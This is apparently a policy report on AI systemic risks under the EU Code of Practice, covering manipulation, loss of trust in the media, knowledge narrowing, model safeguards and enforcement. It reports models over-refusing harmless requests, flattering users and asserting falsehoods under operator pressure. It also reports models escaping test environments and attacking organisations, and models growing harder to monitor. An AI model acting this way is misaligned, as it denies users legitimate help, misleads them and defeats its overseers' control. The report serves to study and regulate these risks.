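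One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

The researchers also tried telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies. The table gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion. The models summarized 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which had a broad conclusion themselves.

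| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across the whole study, asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant will think of one. This explanation is speculative, and they tried only one wording. Claude models were the exception, as their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how broad their conclusions were. Setting a model to produce less random text reduced overly broad conclusions.

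People exaggerate research too, so the researchers took 100 full medical articles and compared the summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote with those that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Experts are a demanding standard for comparison, and university press offices might have done much worse.

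Some of what the study counts as overgeneralisation is harmless. If a trial found that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats, few readers would be misled by a summary saying that it "does not". Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the broader conclusions appeared in the original, not whether they were justified. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. But a provider could cheaply repeat the test on every new model, whereas most societal harms cannot be tested so cheaply.

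### Learning from chatbots and from web search

People may learn less from a summary, even an accurate one, than from finding the information themselves. Melumad and Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants learned about a topic from either a chatbot's synthesis or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for someone else. The researchers theorize that people who use links learn more, even when the core facts are the same, because they have to find and combine the information themselves.

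In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice written after chatbot use less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to take it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). These ratings are stronger evidence than the writers' own sense of how much they had learned.

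PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone deciding about their own medical treatment might ask a chatbot many more questions. The result held, however, for topics that mattered to the participants personally. The experiments compare two ways of learning about the same topic, so they do not measure what people might do with the time a chatbot saves, such as looking up a second topic.

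### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

These studies measure single answers, texts and learning sessions. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks what happens if a whole society relies on AI for a long time. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, together with a narrowing of what they think is available and worth having. His simulation works as follows:

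1. A bell-shaped curve stands for everything there is to know, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails.
2. In each round, 25 people can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do nothing.
3. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge.
4. People earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth. They judge what each kind of sample is worth from the results of earlier rounds.
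5. Every ten rounds, a new generation mistakes public knowledge for everything there is to know, and both people and AI sample from that narrower curve.

Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as other samples, 0.22 when they are 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they are half price. (He describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is more than four times as large.) Choosing the cheaper samples is reasonable for each buyer, but together these choices concentrate public knowledge around the center of the distribution.

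The result depends heavily on three assumptions. The first is how much AI leaves out. In the main version, AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which excludes more than 40% of the distribution. If the limit is two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. The second is how quickly people notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, since those who notice quickly return to full-price samples. The third is generational turnover. Without it, public knowledge loses some of its tails but does not keep narrowing.

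Peterson's own test of real models raises doubts about the first assumption. He asked four models which philosophers had written about human well-being. Aristotle dominated the answers to a simple question. When Peterson asked for thinkers from a named region, such as the Islamic world, the names were much more evenly spread, with the score rising from 0.55 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means that every name is equally common. The models could supply rarer knowledge when asked for it, but nobody in the simulation can ask. However, a student who has never heard of Islamic philosophy probably won't ask about it either, which is close to what Peterson means by a narrowing of what people think is available.

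Knowledge collapse happens to people, who, unlike models, can choose to consult other sources. It could occur even if developers never trained another model. It is easy to confuse with "model collapse". Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues found that models trained indiscriminately on text from earlier models lose the rare parts of the original data. Developers can try to prevent model collapse by keeping human-written text in the training data.

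*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) offers a newer theory in which AI can reduce general knowledge even without giving uniform answers. It assumes that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, and that good personal advice from an AI agent makes this effort less worthwhile. If the advice is accurate enough and people reduce their effort enough in response, general knowledge in the model eventually disappears even though the advice remains good, so a more accurate AI can do more damage. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds to AI advice, and that the model's assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge is increasingly hard to defend.

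### From uniform answers to a narrower society

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that uniform output becomes a problem when a few models supply much of what people read, but is not a problem in itself. A calculation with the Hill-Shannon formula shows how much the problem depends on adoption. The calculation starts with a population that holds 100 equally common accounts of an event. Some people, chosen at random, then switch to whichever of the 100 accounts a chatbot gives.

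| Share of people who switch | Effective number of accounts |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% | 85 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 90% | 2 |

Diversity falls slowly at first and then steeply. But even in the last row, all 100 accounts survive, each held by at least one person in a thousand. Whether society has lost knowledge depends on whether those people write, teach and are listened to. Peterson similarly says that for every hundred people who read a summary of a book, somebody should read the book.

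The calculation also assumes that people accept the chatbot's account and never revisit it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which populations did better when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after it had failed them. But independent sources may become harder to find. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article without further help. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article, even though its content is the model's answer, and other chatbots may later use it as a source. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results cause a similar problem, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

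Evidence from real populations is scarce, and some of it points against homogenisation. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied people's ordinary web use and found that using language models was associated with greater individual exploration and a shift in which parts of the web got attention. This does not rule out homogenisation. If ten people who each read a different local website all switch to the same three sites, each reads more widely, but the group goes from ten sources to three. The association may also arise because curious people are more likely to use chatbots.

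There are good reasons to expect some benefits from chatbots. Many people who ask one about a medical study would otherwise have no answer, because they would never have read the study or searched through 40 web pages. Translation may give individuals access to more knowledge while reducing the variety of knowledge across society. An Estonian reader can now read accounts that previously existed only in English, but if most Estonians rely on those accounts, local ones may lose their audience. Wright and colleagues' results make this concern plausible, although the study did not test answers in other languages.

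Correcting false beliefs also reduces diversity. If a chatbot persuades everyone who believes that vaccines cause autism to change their mind, people will believe fewer different claims, but the public will be better informed. Honest persuasion similarly raised people's scores in Liu and colleagues' quiz. A regulator therefore needs to know which claims disappeared, and whether they were true or reasonable, before treating a fall in diversity as harm.

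None of the studies above measures whether a population's knowledge has narrowed over time. To find out, researchers could ask a large random sample of people every year to explain, for example, what causes inflation, and count distinct explanations and errors separately. They would also need a comparison group, which they could perhaps create by offering some participants a chatbot that presents several schools of thought and others the ordinary version. Both groups would have to answer from memory, since otherwise the researchers might again measure the chatbots' answers instead of people's knowledge.

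## Safeguards built into the model

A provider that judges a risk unacceptable has to reduce it before release. It can change the product around the model, for instance by screening users' requests. It can also build a safeguard into the model itself, by choosing what text the model learns from or by training it further. A built-in safeguard goes with the model into every product that other companies build on it. Companies can easily show that such safeguards change what a model writes, but there is much less evidence that they reduce the number of people who are manipulated or misinformed.

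### The Code's standard

Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". They should still work when people try to get around them by clever wording (jailbreaking) or by retraining the model. The provider must also take into account how it releases the model, because it can repair a weak safeguard later if the model runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies of the parameters once it has published them.

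Samwald and colleagues give eight examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. None of the eight is specific to persuasion, trust or knowledge. The Code sets no figure for "sufficiently robust", but it requires the provider to tell the AI Office about the limits of each safeguard. The provider must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out everything the model can do. For manipulation, this comparison would need real participants.

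The Code also encourages methods that reduce a risk without removing useful abilities. This is hard for persuasion, because lawyers, charities, teachers and election candidates all persuade people for legitimate reasons.

### Refusing influence requests

In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair them with replies that decline, and train the model to make such replies more likely. They also include harmless requests so the model does not learn to refuse everything. Refusal training works best when the request itself reveals the harm. But a pensioner, a party worker and an intelligence officer could all ask for the same post arguing that sanctions hurt German families more than they hurt Russia, and the request would not show which of them sent it.

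Companies report very good results from their own tests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that worked towards an influence operation step by step, the models responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time, respectively.

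In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) use requests that look more like ordinary copywriting. Their system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts claims that would be harmful if many people believed them. Each week they ask 17 models to write social media content supporting 50 of these claims. They word the request in four ways, from simply asking for a post to casting the model as a news influencer or campaigner. None mentions propaganda or the source of the claim.

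Another model then classifies each reply by whether it repeats the claim at full strength, exaggerates it, weakens it or leaves it out. Its main score matched human labels 92% of the time. As a control, the researchers also asked for posts about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

| Model | Promoted the state-backed claim | Wrote the harmless post as asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% |
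| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% |

Models from different companies differed much more than big and small models from the same company, so training choices seem to matter more than size. Safeguards can also weaken from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5 promoted 13% of the claims, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Models complied most when asked directly, so an operator would not need an elaborate story.

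The two columns of the table show how caution about harmful requests can also affect harmless ones. Suppose that one in every 1,000 requests for political posts comes from an influence operation. Out of 100,000 requests, Haiku would decline or weaken 91 of the 100 harmful posts, and GPT-5.6 Sol would do so for 56. But Haiku would also fail to write about 30,000 harmless posts as asked, compared with about 5,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 35 additional harmful posts that Haiku declined or weakened would therefore come with about 25,000 additional harmless posts not written as asked. Many of these would be only slightly worse, since Haiku often lost marks by adding unrequested advice about journalism ethics.

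Some refusals have nothing to do with manipulation. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 96% of the harmless posts but only 18% of posts stating documented facts critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. A regulator that looked only at refusal rates could mistake censorship for a safeguard. The benchmark also leaves out claims fact-checked as true but keeps those that nobody can verify, such as predictions. Some of the posts it counts as harmful are therefore opinions that an ordinary citizen might hold and want help expressing.

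Refusals can also be erratic. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues, and they refused inconsistently.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) suggests why models comply with harmful requests that look ordinary. It found that models refused less often when a request was about improving a document, or when the result would be accurate but misleading because of what it left out. One example is a request to shorten a methods section so that it no longer mentions synthetic images. When the researchers changed requests for help into questions about whether the action was acceptable, refusals by eight models rose from 52% to 88%. The models identified at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct.

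These models could evidently recognise misconduct and still help with it. Better training might correct this. The comparison with political persuasion is limited, however, because a request for a political post may contain no evidence of deception, unlike a request to hide how a study was done.

Refusal training also leaves the underlying ability in place, so anyone who gets past the refusals can use most of it. When Anthropic tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign on their own, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

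### Political even-handedness

A chatbot could also sway people without any outside operator if it consistently favored one political side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company trains against this. The training rewards the model for replies that best fit a list of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

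To measure the result, Anthropic sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair take opposing sides. For example, each might ask for an essay in favour of a different party's healthcare policy. A second model checks whether the replies are equally detailed, helpful and well supported. The tested model would score badly if it wrote three good paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Separate scores measure how often it mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

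In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The small differences among the top models mean little, partly because some models ran with their usual product instructions and others without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

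The automated scoring is consistent but not necessarily correct. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The test also concentrates on American politics and evaluates one reply at a time, so it is weak evidence about how a model would behave in a long conversation before a Polish or Portuguese election.

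OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that
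- refusing without a good reason.

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models. When OpenAI applied the same grading to a sample of real use, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% of responses were political, roughly the share of American Claude conversations in late September 2026 that were about elections, then 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

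Both companies count refusals as a form of bias. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, finds it unclear why, since refusing both sides equally need not be biased in the way that refusing only one side is. Counting refusals as bias also conflicts with the aim of refusing influence requests, because a model that writes every partisan essay would do well on this measure and badly on *InfoOps Bench*. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that no widely accepted definition of neutrality exists to settle such conflicts.

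Even a perfect score for even-handedness would not make a model less persuasive. A model that argues very well for both sides of an issue is even-handed, but a propagandist can still use it to argue for one side. Part of Mythos 5.1's improvement came from treating requests to convince the user of a position more equally. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, Claude models were generally the most persuasive, although Anthropic had been training Claude on traits such as even-handedness since early 2024.

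Anthropic also allows businesses that build on Claude to give it their own political perspective, within its usage rules. A downstream provider could therefore slant its chatbot even though the underlying model had received this training and passed the test.

### Flattery and deception

In preference training, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable.

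Developers can reduce flattery by changing what they reward in training. For instance, they can add conversations in which a user confidently states a mistake, and give the highest score to the reply that politely corrects it. To test for flattery, they can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and count how often the answer changes to match it. Testers also need cases where the user is right, because a model that never changes its answer would pass this test even if it rejected valid corrections.

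OpenAI's measure of how much a model amplifies the user's stance covers political flattery. The GPT-5 models did better on it than GPT-4o and o3, but emotionally charged questions still produced moderate bias overall, and strongly liberal ones had the largest effect. The test evaluates only the models' replies, so it cannot show whether users of the newer models end up with less extreme opinions.

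Training for honesty does not always make a new model more honest than earlier ones. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It was more likely to follow a product developer's instructions to assert something false when the falsehood seemed to do little harm. It also declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

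The weakness of honesty training under pressure matters for manipulation because a business that wanted to mislead its customers would apply that pressure through its instructions to the model. Training that resists only pressure from users would not stop such a business.

### A wider range of answers

Preference training can also make answers more uniform. If most raters choose the best-known explanation of an event, the model learns to give that explanation nearly every time, even though it could give others.

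Verbalized sampling uses a prompt to try to recover other answers the model could give. For example, a user or product prompts the model for five explanations of the fall of Rome instead of one, each with an estimated probability, and then picks among them. This takes more computing because the model writes several answers. It does not alter the model, so it becomes a built-in safeguard only if the provider trains the model to respond this way.

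Diversity-aware preference training changes the rewards instead. The developer discards poor answers, then rewards the good answers that differ most from the model's usual ones. In the invented example of the fall of Rome, Chatbot B's answers nearly always gave invasions as the cause, so its effective number of explanations was 1.8. If training changed the split between the four causes to 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the number would rise to 3.8.

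The method may reduce accuracy, since some explanations are rare because historians have rejected them. The developer needs a quality check that can tell a neglected idea from a wrong one, and should not use the method for questions with a single right answer, such as the safe dose of a medicine.

Both methods mainly give different users different answers. One student might learn about invasions and another about disease, without either finding out that historians disagree. An answer that set out all four causes would teach both students more, even if every user received the same text. A provider could therefore raise its diversity score without helping any individual reader.

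Neither method deals with oversimplification. Developers could reward summaries that keep the limits stated in the original, since asking for accuracy backfired with most models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

### Filtering the training data

All the methods so far adjust a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to stop models from learning hazardous biological knowledge in the first place. Their filter has two stages:

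1. A program searches each document for terms taken from 24,453 texts related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data.
2. A small language model scores the remaining documents and removes those that appear to contain the unwanted knowledge.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about threat-related biology but showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities. Later training can weaken safeguards in downloadable models, but the filtered models resisted this weakening more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards were added after the main training.

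The filter does not stop a model from using dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. The experiments used small models without chat training and tested them with multiple-choice questions, so the results may not hold for the most advanced models.

The researchers did not test the method on persuasion, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would work. Hazardous biology is a precise subject that appears in a small share of documents, but persuasion appears in advertisements, court speeches, sermons, product reviews and letters to friends, and no list of terms would pick it out. Much persuasion also consists of facts. The most persuasive prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments asked for facts and evidence, so a filter that removed persuasive material would also remove much of the factual material that makes models useful.

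O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge from general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which filtering out toxic or other harmful text sometimes made models easier to misuse. One possible explanation is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. This hypothesis raises a problem for the Code, whose example of what to filter is data that might produce undesirable tendencies.

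An influence operation can also put its message in the request, as *InfoOps Bench* does, so the model does not need to have learned the claim during training to write a post about it.

Filtering might work better against propaganda in the training data. According to Quelle and colleagues, the Moscow-based Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles on about 150 domains in 2024, perhaps partly to influence AI models. A developer can easily exclude known domains, which could make a model less likely to repeat their claims to ordinary users. Deciding what to exclude is harder for countries where the state controls most of the media, because removing those sources might leave little local text and limit what the model knows about the country.

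### Measures outside the model

A provider has more evidence than its model for judging whether a request is part of an influence operation. A request for one post about sanctions looks like ordinary copywriting, but batches of requests for hundreds of similar posts from linked accounts do not. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans the use of the company's products for campaign messaging at scale but allows campaigns to use them for everyday writing. A model that handles one request at a time cannot reliably apply that rule. A provider that monitors accounts can, although banned operators may move elsewhere.

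Other measures outside the model support trust more directly. OpenAI adds invisible watermarks to images, and OpenAI and Anthropic direct voters to information from the non-profit Democracy Works. These measures can help even when the model's answer is wrong or out of date.

Product instructions are easy to change, but their effect varies by subject. In Anthropic's tests, the default instructions on Claude.ai raised the share of appropriate responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm from 60% to 94%. In long conversations about misusing Claude in elections, the share was 90% without the instructions and 88% with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

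The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers typically combine several safeguards because each has drawbacks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of opinion rather than a study of results, found that 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would be effective.

### Effects on people

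Strong evidence shows that safeguards against mass persuasion change a model's outputs, but very little shows that they reduce harm. Akbulut and colleagues ran the closest test with people. Gemini used much less manipulative language when instructed not to deceive than when instructed to manipulate, but it was clearly less persuasive only on health. Less manipulative language may therefore protect people on some subjects and do little on others, though the experiments tested temporary instructions rather than training.

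Refusals may be even less effective against a determined operator. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead even after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and *InfoOps Bench* shows how easily an operator could find a more compliant model. Refusals could still deter people with less skill or patience, but test scores cannot measure how many of them give up.

For trust in the media, the evidence is also mostly about outputs, such as fewer errors or more balanced answers. One exception is a study of users by Andrew Hall and two co-authors. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. But trust in a chatbot could rise while trust in newspapers fell, especially if people stopped reading newspapers.

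Some evidence on uniform knowledge comes from what people write. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* found that giving writers AI agents that behaved differently helped preserve the variety of their combined work. This is more direct evidence of the harm than a diversity score for the model alone, but it does not show whether people know more. The tests for oversimplification compare summaries with their sources and do not measure what readers learn from them.

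A provider could test its safeguards on people more directly, because it has versions of the model from before and after the training. It could randomly assign volunteers to one version or the other and compare their opinions, false beliefs or knowledge a month later. Suppose a safeguard reduced a persuasive effect from ten points to eight on a 100-point scale. If final opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the provider would need about 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study had more than 15 times as many participants as both groups combined.

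## Provider reports and enforcement

A provider that tested its safeguards on people would have to share the results with the AI Office, though perhaps not with the public. Companies' documents about their own models are good evidence of what they have promised to do about manipulation, but weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because each company chooses, runs and interprets its own tests.

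### Company frameworks

Several companies had published frameworks for dangerous capabilities before the Code required them, but they disagreed about whether to include manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of its main risks until the company removed it in April 2025. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks a risk only if, among other things, the company can measure it and the harm would be severe and either sudden or irreversible. A slow shift in public opinion fits that last criterion poorly, just as trust in the media poorly fit the criteria in the Code's second draft.

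In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this level if somebody could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Before releasing such a model widely, the company would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro with experiments on people and concluded that it had not reached the level. The definition does not quantify "substantially", so outsiders could not tell how close the model had come even if they knew the size of the effect.

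The frameworks that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published in February 2025 all covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Amazon's and Microsoft's also covered forms of AI autonomy, but none of the three had a risk level for manipulation.

All of these versions except Google's predate the final Code. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have since signed it, but Meta has not. Each signatory needs a tier for harmful manipulation in the Framework it gives the AI Office, even if its other policies don't include one.

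### Tiers for manipulation

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for companies that want to follow the Code. It covers the Code's four specified risks from the point of view of an invented developer, so it is not evidence of any real company's policy. The table gives some of the tiers in the August 2025 version. METR points out that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the suggested safeguards may be too weak.

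| Risk | Tier |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model's guidance significantly raises a non-expert's chance of causing more than 100 deaths |
| Loss of control, through automated AI research | The model completes, half the time, projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
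| Harmful manipulation | The entry opens with a note that "a measurable risk tier should be defined" |

For cyber offence, the tier leads directly to safeguards. Before release, the hypothetical developer would check the identity of anyone using the model's advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. For manipulation, the developer first has to decide what to measure.

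A developer could, for example, set the tier at the persuasiveness of expert humans, but the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 persuasion experiments already exceed that level, so the Code would require a second, higher tier. Honest arguments would also count as dangerous under such a tier.

The extra effect of manipulative tactics is closer to the Code's definition. But in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, that effect was much larger on health than on policy or investments, so a developer that tested only one topic could find an effect above or below its threshold, depending on the topic.

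METR's text also suggests how companies may treat the risks of lost trust in the media and uniform knowledge. The fictional developer in the text reviews a broad set of risks, including risks to freedom of expression and information, and then selects some for full analysis. In the August version, it considers factors such as how fast a harm develops, whether anyone can remedy it, whether it can cascade, and whether a few people can do great damage. These factors closely resemble the characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic under the final Code. A company that copied them could review a gradual loss of trust, find it too slow and diffuse, and never set a tier for it.

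### Model Reports

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report. Samwald and colleagues require it to contain:

- a description of the model, how the provider developed it and how it expects people to use it
- the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of the risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
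- the safeguards in place and their limits
- any reports by independent outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

The random samples make it harder for providers to show the regulator only their best examples. They would help the Office check whether a "manipulation test" contained anything recognisable as manipulation. But five conversations cannot confirm an average effect across several thousand participants. The Office would need the full data for that, including participants' opinions before and after the conversations.

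Developers also need to update their Model Reports. In METR's November 2025 revision, the developer repeats the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months. It can skip the assessment if the model's capabilities, tendencies and uses have not changed since its last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier model. Six months is a sensible interval for catching new hacking techniques, but it may be too short to show a change in what a population believes or knows.

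The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out commercial secrets and details that would help someone defeat a safeguard. Some of this is worth keeping private, since a list of the prompts that make a model most persuasive would be useful to a propagandist. A company seems to have less reason to hide why it decided that loss of trust in the media is not a systemic risk.

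METR's fictional developer publishes model cards that give its reasons for including or excluding risks. If companies did the same, journalists and researchers could challenge an exclusion. Without those reasons, if a published summary doesn't mention risks to the news, readers cannot tell whether the provider assessed them and dismissed them, assessed them and kept the result confidential, or never considered them.

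### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand more than providers choose to show it. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out which power comes from which article of the AI Act:

- Article 91 lets the Office request documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures.
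- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU's enforcement powers include restricting a model's access to its market, and that refusing to answer an information request is itself an offence. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

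Article 93 is hard to use against societal harms. It lets the Office order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright but not the duty to assess systemic risks. The Office can also order a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about such a risk at EU level. For uniform knowledge or loss of trust, the Office would lack the same evidence that providers lack. Article 101 is more practical because it allows fines for breaching the Act's relevant provisions, including Article 55. The Office could therefore fine a provider for failing to assess a systemic risk, without having to prove that the harm has happened.

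The Office can also learn of problems from outside. 高 describes a complaint tool open to any person or organisation, a channel for downstream providers, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. If a chatbot kept attributing invented stories to a broadcaster, the broadcaster could report it through the complaint tool. One complaint would provide little evidence about national trust in news, but hundreds from different publishers would give the Office grounds to ask the provider what it had measured.

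### The first information requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, those with systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55.

Commissioner Virkkunen described the questions to Euractiv, which reported them in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers of the most advanced models stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies and said not every provider had received these questions.

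The figure of more than 30 companies in the same report refers to separate copyright requests, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. It is therefore a poor measure of how widely the Office has examined systemic risk.

These public descriptions don't mention manipulation, trust in the media or shared knowledge. The question about monitoring comes closest. A full answer from a company with a popular chatbot could cover influence operations and wrong answers about voting, but a company could also discuss only hacking and weapons.

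Most of the Office's visible effort then went to loss of control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

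The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

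By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg reported. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said officially only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it had announced no fine.

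Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these cases, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as an open question. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, support a broader reading, because they define a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run and require risk assessment throughout. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

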